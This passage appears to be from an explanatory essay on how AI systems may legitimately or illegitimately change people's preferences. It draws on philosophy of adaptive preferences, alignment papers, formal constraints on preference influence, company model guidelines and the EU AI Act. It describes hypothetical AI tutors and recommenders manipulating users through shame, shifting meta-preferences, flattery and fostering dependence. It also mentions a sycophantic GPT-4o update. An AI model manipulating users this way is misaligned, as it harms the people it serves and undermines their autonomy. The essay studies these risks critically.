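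Asking whether Hannah's judgement is intact gets much closer to what is wrong with the shaming tutor. A parent could check by asking her what she hears in a piece, whether she thinks any of Schoenberg's works are weak, and how she would feel if she learned how the tutor had influenced her. But good lessons change a pupil's judgement too, so "intact" has to mean something like being able to notice and weigh reasons, including reasons to distrust the tutor. A 15-year-old is still developing this ability and a five-year-old barely has it. The standard therefore gives the least guidance about the people whose values a system could shape most.

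Repetition is also a problem for it. People often come to like music simply because they have heard it many times. A tutor that played Schoenberg quietly during Hannah's scales would be changing her taste without giving her reasons, but radio stations do the same to their listeners.

### Sour grapes

The restricted tutor example is a version of the fable in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what is available. In his account, people do this without noticing. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, and from learning through experience.

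One way to tell adaptation from learning is to see whether the preference reverses. Once film music is available again, Hannah will tend to go back to it if she has only adapted, but will probably keep listening to Schoenberg if she has learned to hear something in his music. A company could test this simply by restoring the missing options and waiting. The test wouldn't detect the shaming tutor's influence, though, because shame can last long after the lessons stop.

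Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their conditions. If a surveyor had asked them before the programme whether they were satisfied, their answers would have been poor evidence that they had enough to eat. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Nussbaum and Sen on this point, and adds that an addictive or oppressive environment can change a person's preferences without making them better informed.

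Nussbaum therefore judges how people live by a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as being able to live in good health. Her list has the same strength and weakness as a list of needs. Contentment alone can't raise someone's score, but outsiders can overrule what that person says about their own life.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader objects to treating people with adaptive preferences as if they could not choose for themselves. Suppose a woman always eats last and least. She may believe that she deserves less, or she may be keeping the peace with in-laws who control the money. If she is keeping the peace, she has judged her situation well, and she needs better options rather than a lecture about her preferences. Khader defines adaptive preferences as those that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and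 would probably change if the person could examine them in better ones. Finding out whether a preference fits this definition means working with the person. An AI system that records only who ate what can't tell why the woman eats last.

So approval after the fact is weak evidence that a pupil was taught well rather than manipulated. Suppose 90% of well-taught pupils and 85% of manipulated pupils approve of how their tastes have changed. An auditor who initially considers good teaching and manipulation equally likely, then hears that Hannah approves, should raise the probability of good teaching from 50% to only about 51%. The auditor would learn more by giving her the film music back and seeing how she responds.

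### What people want to want

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that designers can't solve manipulation without learning users' meta-preferences. A penalty on preference shifts, for example, applies when Hannah comes to love Schoenberg, even if she has always wanted to broaden her taste. Path-specific objectives remove the system's incentive to change her preferences, but don't account for whether she would welcome the change. Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis alone can't distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones.

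The two researchers distinguish several things a system might learn. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, which they call a guilty pleasure. That doesn't mean she wants to stop enjoying it, so the system also has to learn which preferences she would like to have in future. One of the researchers, for instance, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them because he feels he is missing out. People also have preferences about what changes their preferences. A man might be happy for a cookery course to give him a taste for mushrooms but object if an advertiser did it.

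Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If an app listed a woman as a fan of 1970s musicals, she could reply that she only watched them with her aunt.

Showing people the app's guesses seems useful and fairly easy. Getting consent is harder, because influence usually comes in small steps. If each of 300 recommendations raised Maria's liking for lentils by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, she might reasonably accept every one and still object to the total increase of 30 points. The app would have to predict the whole course of recommendations and ask her about that.

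Meta-preferences would help most if they were harder to change than ordinary preferences, and Ashton and Franklin say they are more stable. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change even that. Their claim is plausible, but they support it with philosophical work rather than measurements. They also concede that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences in ways the new meta-preferences allow, though how easy that would be is unknown.

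The shaming tutor could do it by first convincing Hannah that serious musicians want to outgrow film music. She would then want to stop liking it, and everything the tutor did afterwards would respect her wishes.

Adding more levels of preference doesn't solve this. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post on how an AI might combine the levels, assumes that higher-order preferences take precedence. Someone might want to stop procrastinating but also want to protect the imagination that comes with it, and a third-order preference could then overrule part of the second-order one. But the post also assumes that people know their meta-preferences only roughly, and warns that relying on what they would have endorsed if asked raises the risk of manipulation. Few people have settled third-order preferences, so most would make up an answer when asked, and whoever asked would influence it.

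Even the wording of a question can affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Hannah would probably give a tutor different answers to "Would you like to broaden your taste?" and "Would you like me to change what you enjoy?"

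Meta-preferences can still make manipulation harder, because a system would have to shift both a person's preferences and their meta-preferences. Meta-preferences would be more reliable if somebody with nothing to gain asked people about them. For example, Hannah's school could ask her what she wants from her lessons and give the tutor the answer.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role instead of treating any of a person's preferences as the target. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. The assistant still has to learn what each user wants, but that is separate from learning how to help.

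They suggest that a good assistant would not presume to be certain about what someone values. When a choice is hard because the options are not comparable, it would help the person understand them without pretending to know which is best. It would let people's values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them, and it would refuse to harm others on its user's behalf.

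Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers are already closer to this than they realise. The people who label data for RLHF usually judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than how much they would personally enjoy it. Training on a user's thumbs-up is different, because the rating may just mean that she liked the answer.

They want the people affected to negotiate the standards. Negotiators only have to agree on a limited set of rules, whereas a system that maximised everybody's preferences would need a common scale for comparing those preferences. Where people haven't actually agreed, developers could use rules that people would hypothetically accept. Nobody should be able to reasonably reject the standards either, a requirement that protects minorities better than counting votes does. For example, if most labellers don't notice a certain kind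 of insult, following the majority will teach the system to permit it, so developers might give more weight to the people it hurts.

Such norms are harder for a system to shift than one person's preferences. The shaming tutor could make Hannah love Schoenberg within a year, but that wouldn't change a rule against humiliating pupils. Norms protect people less over a longer period, because the people who negotiate them also use the assistants. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer models moved participants towards seeing the AI as a friend. If millions of people came to see it that way, they might agree to rules about emotional dependence that they would once have rejected. Giving more weight to those most affected might make this worse, because the heaviest users of companion chatbots, who know the most about them, have also been exposed to the most influence.

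The description of a good assistant also relies on the idea it was supposed to replace, because an assistant that lets values grow in "acceptable" ways needs to know which ways those are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Ammann on this point and leave the answer to negotiation. That is reasonable, because people don't need to share a theory of legitimate change to agree that a tutor must not humiliate children. But such agreements will cover familiar kinds of influence better than new ones.

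### Values with a structure

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) attributes part of the problem to how AI systems represent values. A list of preferences records that a man put his career before his family, but not whether he did so out of ambition or under pressure. More information is lost as it passes from users to companies to markets. A person's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement for the recommender, daily active users for the company, and quarterly revenue for investors.

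Writing values in ordinary language keeps more of their meaning, but Edelman and colleagues think text alone is too imprecise. Suppose a developer tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering. Any of these could count as helpful, and the developer can't be sure the model will choose the same one next time. Values in text can also come from the model itself, when a user in a long conversation accepts whatever it suggests.

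One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. Such a model might exclude anything people want only as a means to something else, such as money. It might also count a new value as an improvement only if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to care about respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when honesty matters and when tact does.

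A designer can use this to distinguish growth from drift. If Hannah used to listen only for tunes and now also listens for how a composer takes them apart, her new way of listening includes the old one and adds to it. If she has merely learned to despise film music, she has lost something without gaining anything. But a capable tutor could teach her to give excellent reasons for a taste it had shamed her into, and the designer couldn't tell from the structure of those reasons where they came from.

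The most developed example is "moral graph elicitation", by Oliver Klingefjord (who also co-wrote the paper) and colleagues. Participants discussed with a language model how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began by saying that she shouldn't have one because of the Bible. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience, and whether the answer connected her choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph.

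In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. That is encouraging for a subject as divisive as abortion, but participants gave their approval afterwards, when they had just been talking to the system under evaluation. The language model may have helped them express what they already cared about, or it may have steered them from firm positions towards milder ones. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to interviewers with different slants, as Jakesch and colleagues did with writing assistants, and comparing the graphs. If the graphs differed, some of the values would be coming from the interviewer.

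Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Its advantage is that people can inspect and dispute a structured value before a system acts on it, which they can't easily do with the weights of a reward model.

### Governing how preferences develop

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran accept that AI systems will change people and ask how to control the process. In *Constructive Alignment*, they divide preferences into four layers:

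- short-term wants, such as wanting to skip piano practice tonight
- instrumental goals, such as passing an exam
- identity, meaning lasting commitments such as being a musician
- values, such as achievement or kindness.

They then treat the person as part of the system to be controlled, as an engineer might treat the temperature of a room. At each step t there is a state of the world x_t, the person's preferences θ_t, and her beliefs b_t. The AI takes an action a_t within an interaction design m_t, which covers matters such as how it presents options and asks for feedback. The next state follows a probability distribution that depends on all five:

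(x_t+1, θ_t+1, b_t+1) ~ P( · | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

This usefully extends the DR-MDP by separating beliefs from preferences, both of which Carroll and colleagues include in θ. It also separates what the AI chooses, such as which piece to play, from what the designers choose, such as whether the screen shows Hannah a score for good taste. Retraining the tutor won't help if the score made her ashamed of film music.

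The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing over the whole course of events, though it can only estimate that wellbeing. Five constraints limit how it may do so. The table lists each constraint with ways a system could satisfy it and still treat someone badly.

| Constraint | Requirement | A bad way to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The four layers don't conflict too much | Talk a smoker out of wanting to quit |
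| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't regret the outcome, judged by her final preferences | Shape those final preferences |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to a baseline | Leave an addict addicted |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences don't grow | Tell only the truths that favour one side, if nobody checks the overall impression |
| Empowerment | When the system is unsure what someone wants, it keeps her options open | Discourage every commitment |

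Sour grapes are a particular problem for inner coherence, because the fox's preferences become more coherent once its wants no longer conflict with what it can get. Kanwal and Tran would prefer to restore coherence by revising lower layers to fit higher ones, but their formula measures only the amount of conflict, not which layer was revised. The constraints work better together. For example, talking the smoker out of quitting would make him more coherent, but it might exceed the limit on influence.

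That limit uses the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π_0:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π_0])

The sum of Δ(t) over all the steps must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed δ_max. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula applies it to the whole gap. Suppose Hannah's liking for Schoenberg would have stayed at 10 out of 100 without the tutor, and rises by 2 points a month with it. If δ_max is 5, the tutor breaks the limit in the third month, when the gap reaches 6, although her liking never rose by more than 2 points in a month. A real speed limit would apply to how much the gap grows each month.

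The budget has a similar flaw. After a year, the gap is 24 points and the monthly gaps add up to 156. If the tutor then stops influencing her and she keeps her new taste, the second year adds another 288. A change that lasts therefore uses far more of the budget than one that fades, even if it lasts because she is glad of it. Designers could easily correct both formulas, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

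The system can influence most of the model's inputs, because it has to infer preferences from behaviour, feedback and language, which all change when the person does. Epistemic integrity is the exception. An auditor can check whether a flight exists or a medicine works without asking the user, which makes it the easiest constraint to enforce. But it applies only to facts, and Hannah can be ashamed of liking film music without holding any false beliefs.

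Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the baseline and every limit as open research questions, and don't claim to have a finished method. They also suggest that the requirements should increase with a system's influence, so that an AI companion used every night would face stricter limits than a translation tool. A regulator could adopt that idea without settling the mathematics.

### What developers' documents and the law require

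AI companies have had to write rules about acceptable influence without waiting for a theory of it. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts a user's reliance on the model if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Under the same document, Claude may influence people through evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, but may appeal to emotions only where this is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should suspect that something has gone wrong.

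A familiar weakness of endorsement on reflection is that someone has to estimate it, and during a conversation that is Claude itself. The disclosure test is more practical. A tutor that explains could tell Hannah what it was doing and carry on, but one that shames her would probably lose its influence over her if it admitted that it was praising her to make her drop film music.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, a model should not flatter users or steer them to serve the model's own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The addition addresses cases like the woman who stopped phoning her sister, whether or not she is content with the arrangement.

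Both documents set standards that don't change when a single user's preferences do, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. But their values are written as text, so they have the looseness that Edelman and colleagues criticise. Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that the trained model will follow it. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

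The European Union's AI Act goes further because it is law. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be either the aim or the effect, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it didn't intend it. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

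The article tests the process of influence and also compares what the person did with what they would have done otherwise. This comparison is a legal counterpart of the inaction baseline. But the article concerns decisions, and preferences can change gradually without any single decision that a court could examine. It also requires significant harm, which excludes most changes of taste. A chatbot that manipulated a gambler into stealing could well fall under the ban. An app that taught Maria to prefer lentils almost certainly would not, and neither would a tutor that shamed Hannah into giving up film music, unless the shame itself did her significant harm.
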